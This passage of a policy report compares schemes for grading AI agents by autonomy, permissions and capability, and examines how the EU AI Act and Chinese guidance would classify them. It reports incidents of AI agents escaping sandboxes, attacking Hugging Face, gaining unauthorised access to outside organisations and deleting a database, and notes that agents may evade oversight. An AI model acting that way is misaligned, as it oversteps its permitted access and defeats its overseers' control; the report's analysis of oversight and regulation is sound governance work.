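A test of a model leaves out the accounts and data that a deployer will later connect to the model. The pass mark can also mislead. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a single approval from its user. In a test without a user, the first would pass and the second would fail, although the risk is nearly the same if the user just clicks "yes".

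### Autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. Their five levels follow the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's views |
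| 4 | Approver | Stops only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone; the user can read the log and switch it off |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an older scale on which autonomy rises as models become more capable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and capability as separate, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs unattended all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and very little power.

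One proposal is for an outside body to issue autonomy certificates. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher, and the body would run its own tests. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so adding a tool that can change a database, for instance, would require a renewal.

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity uses a similar scale in its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues. According to PPC Land (2026), the scale runs from level 0, direct human control, to level 5, where the user only observes. Agents at levels 4 and 5 need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions that depend on the agent's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organisation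 authorises an agent to do, from "hands on" to "mind off". It predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three of its five levels, where a person can still supervise and interrupt the agent.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would look inside the model instead. They divide agency into three dimensions: preference rigidity (how consistently the model keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking) and goal persistence (how it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles). They hope to measure each one with a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The same research would also identify a direction in which to shift those numbers, so that each dimension could be turned up or down. If *h*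 is the network's internal state at some layer and *v* is the direction for persistence, the software would replace *h* with *h* + α*v* and adjust α until the probe's reading reached a target between −1 and 1.

With a working measure of agency, regulators could require tests before deployment and set limits for each field of use. An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. Insurers could charge more for high-agency systems, and a law could set a ceiling on agency for all developers.

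Goal persistence seems worth measuring, given how long OpenAI's agents kept going in July. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiments for their proposal, and they acknowledge that it needs validation. A company that rents access to a hosted model usually can't read its internal states, so the model provider would have to do the measuring. The score would also leave out what the agent can access.

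An agent's autonomy is a good measure of how likely a person is to catch its mistakes in time. It may also help decide who is responsible. The think tank interface cites Britain's law on automated vehicles, which moves liability from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. But autonomy is a weak measure of how bad a mistake could be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses a second axis for the power of an agent's actions, and treats high autonomy as acceptable even in strictly regulated settings if the agent can only read data. This is too lenient for agents on a network. The Medicare breach consisted of reading and copying files, and an agent that reads a password may be able to use it elsewhere.

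### Actions and permissions

Osogami would regulate what agents do, regardless of how developers built them. The proposal is aimed at human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, though its mechanism could apply to smaller harms. A developer or deployer would submit three things to a regulator:

- a description of the agent's action space;
- the autonomy limit, the longest sequence of actions it may take before a person must step in, with an explanation of how the company counts them;
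- safety evidence, such as test results and past performance, for shorter sequences.

Every action on the list must be acceptable by itself in normal circumstances. A long series of harmless steps can still produce a harmful result, so Osogami raises the limit on sequence length gradually. Sequences of length *T* are acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of length *T* − 1 carry very low risk. If agents of one type have a clean record up to 49 actions, the regulator could allow 50. At the limit, the agent would consult a person or shut itself down. Osogami prefers this to monitoring the agent's surroundings because nobody can observe the whole state of an open network, while an agent's own actions are easy to record.

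Evidence could cover only a sample of "all sequences", because even an agent with just ten possible actions has 10⁴⁹ different sequences of length 49. A sample is more reassuring about ordinary mistakes than about an attacker who looks for a sequence that nobody has tried. Osogami also considers an agent unfit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that its individual actions are safe. Applied strictly, this rule would take most coding agents that can use a command line off the market.

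The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework is easier to use. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) developed it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and a Singapore university. An organisation first describes the agent's parts, the system's design and the agent's capabilities, meaning what it can do on its own with its tools, such as running code, making payments or managing a system's settings. Each of these is linked to entries in a register of known risks. The organisation rates every applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must deal with those that reach its chosen thresholds. Some of the listed controls are compulsory, others can be adapted, and a third group is recommended for high-risk systems.

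Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents. A research assistant that searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 reach the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. A coding agent that builds and runs web apps has 48, of which 25 reach the thresholds. The gap between 10 and 25 overstates the difference between the agents, because the research assistant's company ignores risks with a likelihood below 4, while the coding agent's company ignores only those below 3. Organisations can set their own thresholds for internal management, but in a law the regulator would have to set them, or companies could shorten their lists by raising the thresholds.

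*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different scheme. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reach, reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people it could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, as does level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The published formula also includes the average score, but this doesn't affect the result, because an agent with no score above 1 has an average of 1, and any agent with a 2 is already in the middle tier.

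*Recursive Governance* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result with a formula, *R* = 0.6(*I* × *A*) + 0.4*T*. *I* is impact, up to 10, *A* is autonomy, up to 5, and *T* is the risk from tool access, up to 20. An agent needs a score of at least 15.2 to leave the lowest-risk tier and 28.5 to reach the highest. Tool access can contribute at most 8 points, so it cannot move an agent out of the lowest tier on its own.

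### The three agents under each scheme

Placing an agent under Boddy and Joseph's scheme requires measuring it, so their row instead gives a plausible limit for the agent's field of use. The other placements follow from the descriptions of the agents in the first section.

| Scheme | Office assistant | Coding agent | Penetration-testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osogami | Eligible, with a limit: a short list covers its actions | Unfit as configured: a command line makes the list open-ended | Unfit as configured: its command line is equally open-ended, and a single exploit can do harm |
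| Boddy and Joseph | Loose limit: routine office work | Medium limit: changes stay on a test server until release | Tight limit on independence: it attacks live networks |
| Ning and Ding | Probably Socially-Aware Interactor: it handles a person's correspondence | Confined Actor: almost no social role | Confined Actor: almost no social role |
| Khoo and colleagues | Moderate list of controls: it pays and writes to outsiders | Long list: it runs code and manages files and systems | Long list, with higher impact ratings: the client's systems are live |
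| Feng and colleagues | Level 4: it stops for purchases above the limit | Level 4: it stops for releases to customers | Level 5: the specialist watches and can halt it |
| Berkeley profile, as described by PPC Land | Probably level 4: stronger oversight | Probably level 4: stronger oversight | Level 5: stronger oversight |
| Liu and colleagues | Tier 3 (highest): it uses an outside booking service and sends email | Tier 3: it has the open internet | Tier 3: it has level 5 autonomy and reaches another organisation's systems |

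The Berkeley levels and Liu and colleagues' tiers put all three agents under the strictest duties, so a regulator could not use either to distinguish between the agents. Ning and Ding's tiers rank the office assistant above the agent that breaks into networks. Khoo and colleagues' framework separates the agents most usefully, but it produces a list of controls rather than a tier, which would make it awkward to write into a statute.

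The placements are also less certain than they look in a table. Liu and colleagues put a typical shopping or payments agent in the middle tier, with the lowest score for "action authority". In their rubric, that score is only for agents that read or advise, while agents with full authority to carry out transactions get a 3. If Liu and colleagues can apply their own rubric this loosely, a company with a product to sell will too. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work, and Ning and Ding say their own scores need it before they are used in regulation.

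### One new credential

Suppose the retail company gives its coding agent an administrator's password for the live order database. The model, the tools and the instructions stay the same. On Liu and colleagues' rubric, reasonable scores would be:

| Dimension | Before | After | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | 2 | 3 | It could edit code and files; now it can also alter live orders |
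| Blast radius | 2 | 3 | A fault affected one team; now it affects the public shop |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | The company can rebuild a test server, but may not recover lost orders |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 3 | It saw internal code; now it sees customers' personal data |
| System reach | 3 | 3 | It has the open internet in both cases |
| Data egress | 3 | 3 | It can send data anywhere in both cases |
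| Other six dimensions, together | 9 | 9 | No change |
| Total (average) | 22 (1.83) | 27 (2.25) | |
| Tier | 3 | 3 | |

The password plainly raises the stakes, but the agent's tier stays the same because its internet access had already put it at the top. If the company had kept the agent off the internet, with a 2 for both reach and egress, the password would have moved it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Under this rule, once one dangerous permission has put an agent in the top tier, adding more doesn't change its classification.

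*Recursive Governance* has a different problem, because an agent's tier can depend on how the assessor classifies the password. An agent with an impact of 4, an autonomy of 3 and a tool score of 12 scores 12.0 overall, which puts it in the lowest tier. If the assessor treats the password as raising impact from 4 to 9, the overall score becomes 21.0 and the agent moves to the middle tier. If the assessor treats it as more tool access and raises the tool score from 12 to 16, the overall score is 13.6 and the agent stays in the lowest tier.

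Under Osogami's rule, the answer depends on how the company wrote its list of actions. "Run a command on a server" covers both the test server and the live database, so moving the agent from one to the other could increase the danger without changing the declaration. A usable declaration would have to name the machines and accounts as well as the type of action. The move would then add new entries, and because the evidence from the test server would have little bearing on them, the agent would have to start again with a short limit.

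In one example, Khoo and colleagues rate the impact of a coding agent deleting a database at 3 out of 5, because the app never leaves a test environment. With the live password, this rating would have to go up. The password does not change the agent's training compute, declared purpose, tested ability or social role. The agent's autonomy level also stays the same, though Feng and colleagues' certificate would probably lapse because its terms include the agent's tools and surroundings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists a change of credentials among the events that alter an agent's risk, along with a new model or tool. A tier rule that leaves out credentials will miss one of the most common ways an agent becomes dangerous.

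### Can autonomy be counted in steps?

The Berkeley profile suggests that a person should check an agent after a set time without supervision or a set number of calls to other software. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that agents do not work in separate steps with natural pauses between them. An agent may search, judge the results, fetch data and delegate part of the work to another agent in a single cycle. By the time the count reaches the threshold, the agent has already made the decisions that matter. The objection would also apply to Osogami's limit.

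Every step an agent takes through a tool call passes through its software, which can count the calls and enforce a limit of, say, fifty. But the count is a poor measure of how much the agent does. An agent can delete 500 files with 500 commands or with one, and a single command can start a script that runs for hours.

A ratio of human interventions to steps is an unreliable basis for tiers because it depends on how the developer divides the work. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) proposes an autonomy index for each task, which is 1 minus the number of human interventions divided by the number of steps. One approval in a four-step task gives 0.75. If the developer splits the same work into sixteen smaller steps, one approval gives 0.94, even though the agent has the same freedom as before. The task also counts twice as heavily in the overall average because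 it now looks complex.

Osogami anticipates part of the problem and suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world. This would leave out the model's private reasoning, but still count an email to a colleague and the deletion of a customer database as one action each. A limit on each agent also allows a large total when many agents act together. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the July attack had been limited to 50 actions, they could have taken 35,000 between them. Osogami would count the connected actions of all the agents as one graph, which works if a central controller directs them or if they report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

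Others don't use steps. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score the code that runs an agent for the impact it allows and the oversight it provides, without starting the agent. Feng and colleagues accept this as an easy first look, but want to see how the agent works with a user. In their test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. A user then gives it more and more help until it reaches a fixed success rate, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. Because a better model needs less help, this test too may partly measure ability.

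The objection rules out step counts as a basis for tiers. A step limit can still serve as a safety device, because it stops a runaway agent. For dangerous actions, the Stanford critique is right that approval beforehand is preferable, provided the requests are rare enough for people to read them.

### Combining ability and permissions

A model that can break into defended networks might run on a computer with no network connection, while a small, older model has administrator rights over a company's whole network. A tier based on compute or tested ability puts the first model at the top and the small one at the bottom. Liu and colleagues' tiers would reverse the order. *Recursive Governance* could even put the small model in the lowest-risk tier. If a person approves each of its steps, its autonomy score is only 1, and its total is just 14.0 points even with maximum scores for impact and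 tools.

The small model is dangerous because it can do damage without skill. Khoo and colleagues cite a Replit coding tool that wiped a software company's database in 2025. The sealed model is safe as long as its sandbox holds, but OpenAI's sandboxes failed in July. Permissions determine what an agent can damage with the access it was given, and ability determines how much more access it can get. Sorting agents by permissions alone therefore ignores the chance that barriers will fail, and sorting them by ability alone ignores the harm an incompetent agent can do with extensive access.

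Some proposals already consider an agent's authority and access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* starts from capability and raises a system's tier if the system has delegated authority over external actions, or if it can acquire resources or create further agents. A companion report to the Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers managing agent risk, and the first of its principles is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs.

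Combining ability and permissions into one number would bring back the problems of the two formulas above: multiplying lets a low score hide a high one, and taking the higher score hides increases in the lower one. It would be better to grade ability and permissions separately and attach different duties to each. A high grade for permissions would require narrow credentials, backups and approval before irreversible actions. A high grade for ability would require monitoring and proof that the barriers hold. A sandbox should lower an agent's grade only if somebody has tested it against a model at least as capable as the one inside.

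The office assistant, running on a strong current model, would get a high grade for ability and a moderate one for permissions, so its provider would mostly have to show that a malicious email can't give it more access. The coding agent would get grades close to the penetration-testing agent's on both measures. Its makers would dislike that, but the two agents can run much the same programs.

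## How does the EU AI Act classify agents?

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mostly by the purpose for which the provider supplies them. It separately classifies general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, by how capable they are. Both classifications apply to an agent built on such a model. Neither depends on the agent's permissions, so an agent can gain an administrator's password without moving into a higher tier.

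### The ladder for systems

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every part of this definition. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

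| Tier | Provision | What puts a system there | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Article 5 | One of nine practices, such as social scoring or harmful manipulation | Eight since February 2025; the ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, by use | Article 6(2), Annex III | A listed use in one of eight areas, such as employment or critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
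| High-risk, by product | Article 6(1), Annex I | It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval | From 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Article 50 | It interacts with people or generates content | Since 2 August 2026, with some extra time for older systems |
| Minimal risk | None | Everything else | No added duties |

The high-risk dates come from a 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment postponed the Annex III rules by sixteen months and the Annex I rules by a year. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows an official "harmonised" standard, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines for writing these standards. They had published only one by October 2026, on quality management,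 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month.

The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation determine a system's intended purpose. Under Article 6(3), a provider may declare that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

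### The example agents on this ladder

A fourth example, from Nannini and colleagues, is a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails.

| Question | Office assistant | Coding agent | Penetration-testing agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice? | No | No | No | No |
| Annex I product or safety component? | No | No | No | No |
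| Annex III use? | No: email, calendar and travel | No: software work | No: security testing | Yes: recruitment, point 4(a) |
| Transparency duties? | Yes: it writes to outsiders | Yes, but they are light: its user knows it is a machine | Few or none: it deals mainly with a specialist | Yes: it chats with candidates |
| Result | Transparency tier | Transparency tier | Transparency tier at most | High-risk |

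The recruitment agent might have access only to a folder of CVs, a calendar and an email account. It is still high-risk because Annex III lists uses that can harm people's health, safety or rights, and recruitment is on the list because a biased ranking can keep a qualified person out of a job. Software development and security testing are not listed, so the coding agent's command line and open internet connection do not affect its tier.

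This approach is reasonable for protecting job applicants but poor for protecting computer networks. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity explicitly identifies open-ended code execution, which the coding agent routinely does, as a risk. But that standard supports the duties for high-risk systems, so the AI Act does not require the coding agent's provider to meet it.

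### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, could move some agents into a higher risk tier. Under the draft, classification doesn't depend only on the purpose a provider states in its terms of service. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the system's intended purposes include high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. A clause in the contract isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

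How a provider advertises an agent can therefore affect its classification more than which systems the agent can access. An office assistant sold as a tool for email and travel stays in the transparency tier. If the provider sells the same software as an assistant for "any task in your company", and nothing in its materials rules out ranking job applicants, the assistant becomes high-risk.

New features can have the same effect. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Annex III covers only sufficiently significant decisions about workers. Allocating office space and lunch times is not covered, but giving shifts to the most punctual employees is. The office assistant could make a covered decision using only the calendar it already manages.

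A deployer can also change an agent's class. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. If the retail company told its coding agent to screen applicants for programming jobs, the company would have to meet the high-risk requirements that had not applied to the agent's maker.

#### Linked agents

Suppose a company splits the recruitment agent into one agent that extracts qualifications from CVs, a second that scores them, and a third that writes to the candidates. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines treat the three as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose or materially influence a decision about a person. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, says that parts of such a system can't use the Article 6(3) filter. Freshfields notes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable and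 do only procedural or preparatory work. An agent that finds a free meeting room for the interview would probably qualify for this exception.

This closes an obvious loophole, but it combines only the agents' purposes, not their capabilities. A thousand coding agents working together still have no listed purpose, so the group stays in the same tier as a single coding agent. Similarly, the number of agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face would not have changed their classification.

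#### Human involvement

Under the draft guidelines, a person's involvement also doesn't lower an agent's class. As Arthur Cox explains, a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. In an example from Simon and colleagues, a system that scores CVs for suitability is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. On Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, by contrast, an agent's level drops when its user takes over more of the decisions.

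The Commission's approach is safer because a busy recruiter may simply accept the agent's ranking. It also avoids rewarding a company for adding an approval button that nobody uses properly. The human role still matters under Article 6(3), which can exempt a system that only improves work a person has already finished.

#### Are the guidelines final?

The Commission's guidelines appear to be still in draft. The consultation closed on 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission had scheduled adoption for the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no formal timetable. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow it anyway.

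### When an agent protects critical infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Simon and colleagues report that the draft guidelines tie "critical" to the essential services of organisations that governments have designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

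A component can count as a safety component because it has a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property. Simon and colleagues illustrate both criteria with a lift. Software that shuts the lift down when its cable is worn has a safety function. Software that sets the speed of the doors has no safety function, but it still counts because its failure could injure someone. Software that only chooses the order of the floors is not a safety component.

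Suppose a designated water company buys the coding agent. While the agent writes billing software, it remains in the transparency tier. If the company connects it to the control system and has it close valves when the pressure becomes dangerous, the agent has a safety function and becomes high-risk. An agent that adjusts the pumps to save electricity is harder to classify. It would probably be high-risk if a malfunction could burst a pipe or stop the supply, but not if separate equipment kept the pressure within safe limits.

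Access to a control system doesn't by itself make an agent a safety component. An agent that only writes weekly reports could hold a password for the system, and could close valves by mistake, without becoming one. Recital 55 of the Act also excludes components that serve only cybersecurity purposes. A defensive agent with administrator rights over a power company's whole network, or a penetration-testing agent that attacks the network to find its weaknesses, could therefore fall outside the high-risk class.

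### The ladder for models

The Act's second classification has two main tiers. The lower tier covers all general-purpose models, and their providers must document them. The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. A model enters this tier if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs (Article 51(2)). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold under Article 51(1)(b), either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

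Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Point (e) adds the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission confirms in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that these factors can be decisive. This is the only place where the Act's tiers depend directly on the defining traits of agents.

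The systemic-risk rules would apply in the same way to all four example agents if they ran on a strong current model, since even Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is above the compute threshold. The model provider would have to address systemic risk whether its customers used the model to book flights or to break into networks. The firms that build the agents would have these duties only if they also provided the model.

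The Act thus imposes almost no duties on the penetration-testing agent as a system, but places its model in the highest tier. This is defensible because the Commission includes loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of these models must address (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). One model can also power thousands of agents, so it is efficient to require safeguards from its provider.

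The Act leaves a worse gap for a small, older model with administrator rights over a company's network. The model's training compute is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the Commission would have little reason to designate it, because the Annex XIII criteria concern the model and not the access that one deployer gives it. If the agent does ordinary office or software work, both the system and its model rank near the bottom of their respective risk classifications.

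### Duties across the life cycle

High-risk systems and systemic-risk models have duties that continue after release, so the Act is already partly a life-cycle regime.

| Stage | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Risk management (Article 9), data quality (10), technical documentation (11) | Evaluation, including tests by simulated attackers; assessment of systemic risks (55) |
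| Release | Conformity assessment (43), with logging (12), human oversight (14) and cybersecurity (15) built in | Notice to the Commission (52); technical documentation (53) |
| Operation | Oversight and log-keeping by the deployer (26); post-market monitoring (72) and incident reports (73) by the provider | Reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and protection of the model against theft (55) |
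| Update | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification (43) | Continued risk assessment (55) |
| Retirement | Provider keeps the documentation for ten years (18) | No specific duty to withdraw access |

Risk management under Article 9 must run throughout the system's life. For a recruitment agent, this means checking for bias before the first customer uses it and again once real applications arrive. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

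Agents make some of these duties harder to fulfil. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may produce agents that evade oversight, and a stop button that relied on such an agent's cooperation would fail. On cybersecurity, they argue that limits on an agent's access should be enforced outside the model. For example, a malicious CV might lead the recruitment agent to open salary records even if its prompt forbids this, but not if its account has no access to them.

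In post-market monitoring, the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use. According to FPF, the Commission must still publish guidance on the monitoring plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that separate draft guidance covers when a provider "becomes aware" and how to judge whether the AI system caused the incident.

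None of these duties covers cancelling a retired agent's credentials, although the deployer's general security obligations under other laws might. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, may also apply to some agents. The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to the Act's duties for providers of these models. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Code does not give signatories the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

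The Code's safety chapter deals with agents more directly than the rules for AI systems do. The Commission points to several provisions that require providers to consider a model's autonomous abilities and its use in agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar difference on malicious misuse: the Act contains relatively little on it, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires the provider to assign four responsibilities within the company, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and providing assurance. The provider must describe in its safety framework how it has assigned them, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

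A clear division of responsibility could have mattered after OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when staff let the test run continue. It would have established in advance who owned that risk and who was meant to check the owner's judgement. It would not have guaranteed a better decision, and OpenAI had signed the Code before the attack.

### The exclusion of testing

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Other EU law still applies to these activities, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place clearly under either the exclusion or real-world testing. It began as a sandboxed test, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition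 well.

In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the attack, and also Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office, which has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August, had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

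Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service under the AI Act. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

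Scannell's reading fits the text better. A system is placed on the market or put into service only if somebody supplies it for use, and OpenAI didn't supply the escaping agents to anyone. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the EU AI Act covers them.

The Commission has a stronger case with models that are for sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of that model, and the model's behaviour in the July attack is relevant to the assessment. This argument doesn't apply to the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack.

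The requests so far would be useful under either reading. They cover, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how each company has changed its security and risk assessment since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These requests don't mean the Commission has found that either company broke the law.

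### Substantial modification and drift

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified after release. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

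If the recruitment agent's provider extends it to recommend employees for promotion, the agent's purpose has changed, and the provider can easily see that a new assessment is due. When switching the agent to a new calendar service, the provider can check that the rankings stay the same and continue without a new assessment.

Drift, in which an agent's behaviour changes without an update, is harder to assess. Suppose the agent keeps notes on which candidates the recruiters rejected, and after some months begins to mark down applicants from one university. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the provider foresaw the change and whether the agent still meets the requirements, including those on bias. The provider cannot answer either question until it notices the change and finds the cause.

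Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. A provider that can't trace how its agent has changed can't tell whether the agent is still accurate, whether the instructions for human overseers still describe it, or whether it needs a new assessment. Passing the first assessment doesn't help, because the provider can't show that the results still apply to the agent in use.

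But the conclusion applies only to untraceable drift, and providers can make drift easier to trace. The recruitment agent's provider could keep the model version fixed, save each change to the instructions and memory, log every tool call, and have the agent rank the same set of test CVs each week. The provider could then trace a sudden change in the ranking to a particular note or update. This is feasible for an agent with a narrow job, as long as the model provider doesn't alter a hosted model without notice. It is much harder for an agent with an open-ended task, because no fixed set of tests represents the range of things it might do.

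The coding agent has such a task and changes with every package it installs. But none of this applies to it, because it isn't high-risk. The Act would require no new assessment if the retail company gave the agent the password to the live order database.

### Does the Act regulate the wrong thing?

Gardhouse and colleagues see a more fundamental problem than the list of uses. They criticise the Act as artefact-centric, meaning that it governs discrete models and systems, while many of an agent's risks arise from the setting in which it is used. They argue that the Act makes three assumptions that hold for many conventional systems but not for agents: that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role.

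The main example is a vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run as an agent, choosing the stock and setting the prices. It lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An assessment at Anthropic would not have predicted the result at the Journal, where different people were trying to talk the agent into bad deals. The stakes were small, but an agent with access to a network could be just as easy to manipulate.

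The Commission says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Nannini and colleagues defend the lack of a separate category as a deliberate choice by lawmakers, who wanted definitions that would not need updating with every new design.

This answer is correct about coverage, which Gardhouse and colleagues mostly accept, but it does not resolve their criticism. The coding agent is an AI system under Article 3(1), but its provider has to do little more than give a transparency notice. For the recruitment agent, the Act's requirements for risk management and post-market monitoring answer part of the criticism because they extend to the system's use in its real setting. Providers of the agents most able to damage other people's computers usually have no such duties.

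The Commission could narrow the gap without a new law, but only slightly. It reviews Annex III every year and may add uses, but Article 7(1) limits additions to the eight areas already listed. Critical infrastructure is one of those areas, so the Commission could perhaps add agents that administer a power company's network. Coding agents with broad access to ordinary companies' networks fall outside all eight. The EU's lawmakers would have to amend the Act again to classify those agents as high-risk based on their network access.

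## How do China and Singapore grade an agent's authority to act?

The EU sorts whole systems into classes, while China and Singapore also look at individual actions. Under their approach, an agent may take some actions alone, needs approval for others and must leave the rest to a person. China set out this approach in a policy document in May 2026, four months after Singapore published voluntary guidance with a similar idea.

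### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", a definition that covers all three example agents.

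Point 6 divides decisions into three classes:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised it;
- decisions that the agent may make by itself.

Even in the third class, the user keeps the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it. The agent must also stay within what the user has authorised.

The Opinions do not list which decisions belong in which class, or specify who should draw up the list. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026), a state news agency report, describes a phone whose owner says only that they are going home at six and need a car. The phone's agent chooses the car and the route without the owner opening an app. The owner has clearly authorised a ride, but nobody has yet defined whether that includes a more expensive car, or giving a home address to an unfamiliar taxi company.

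### Sectors, standards and identity

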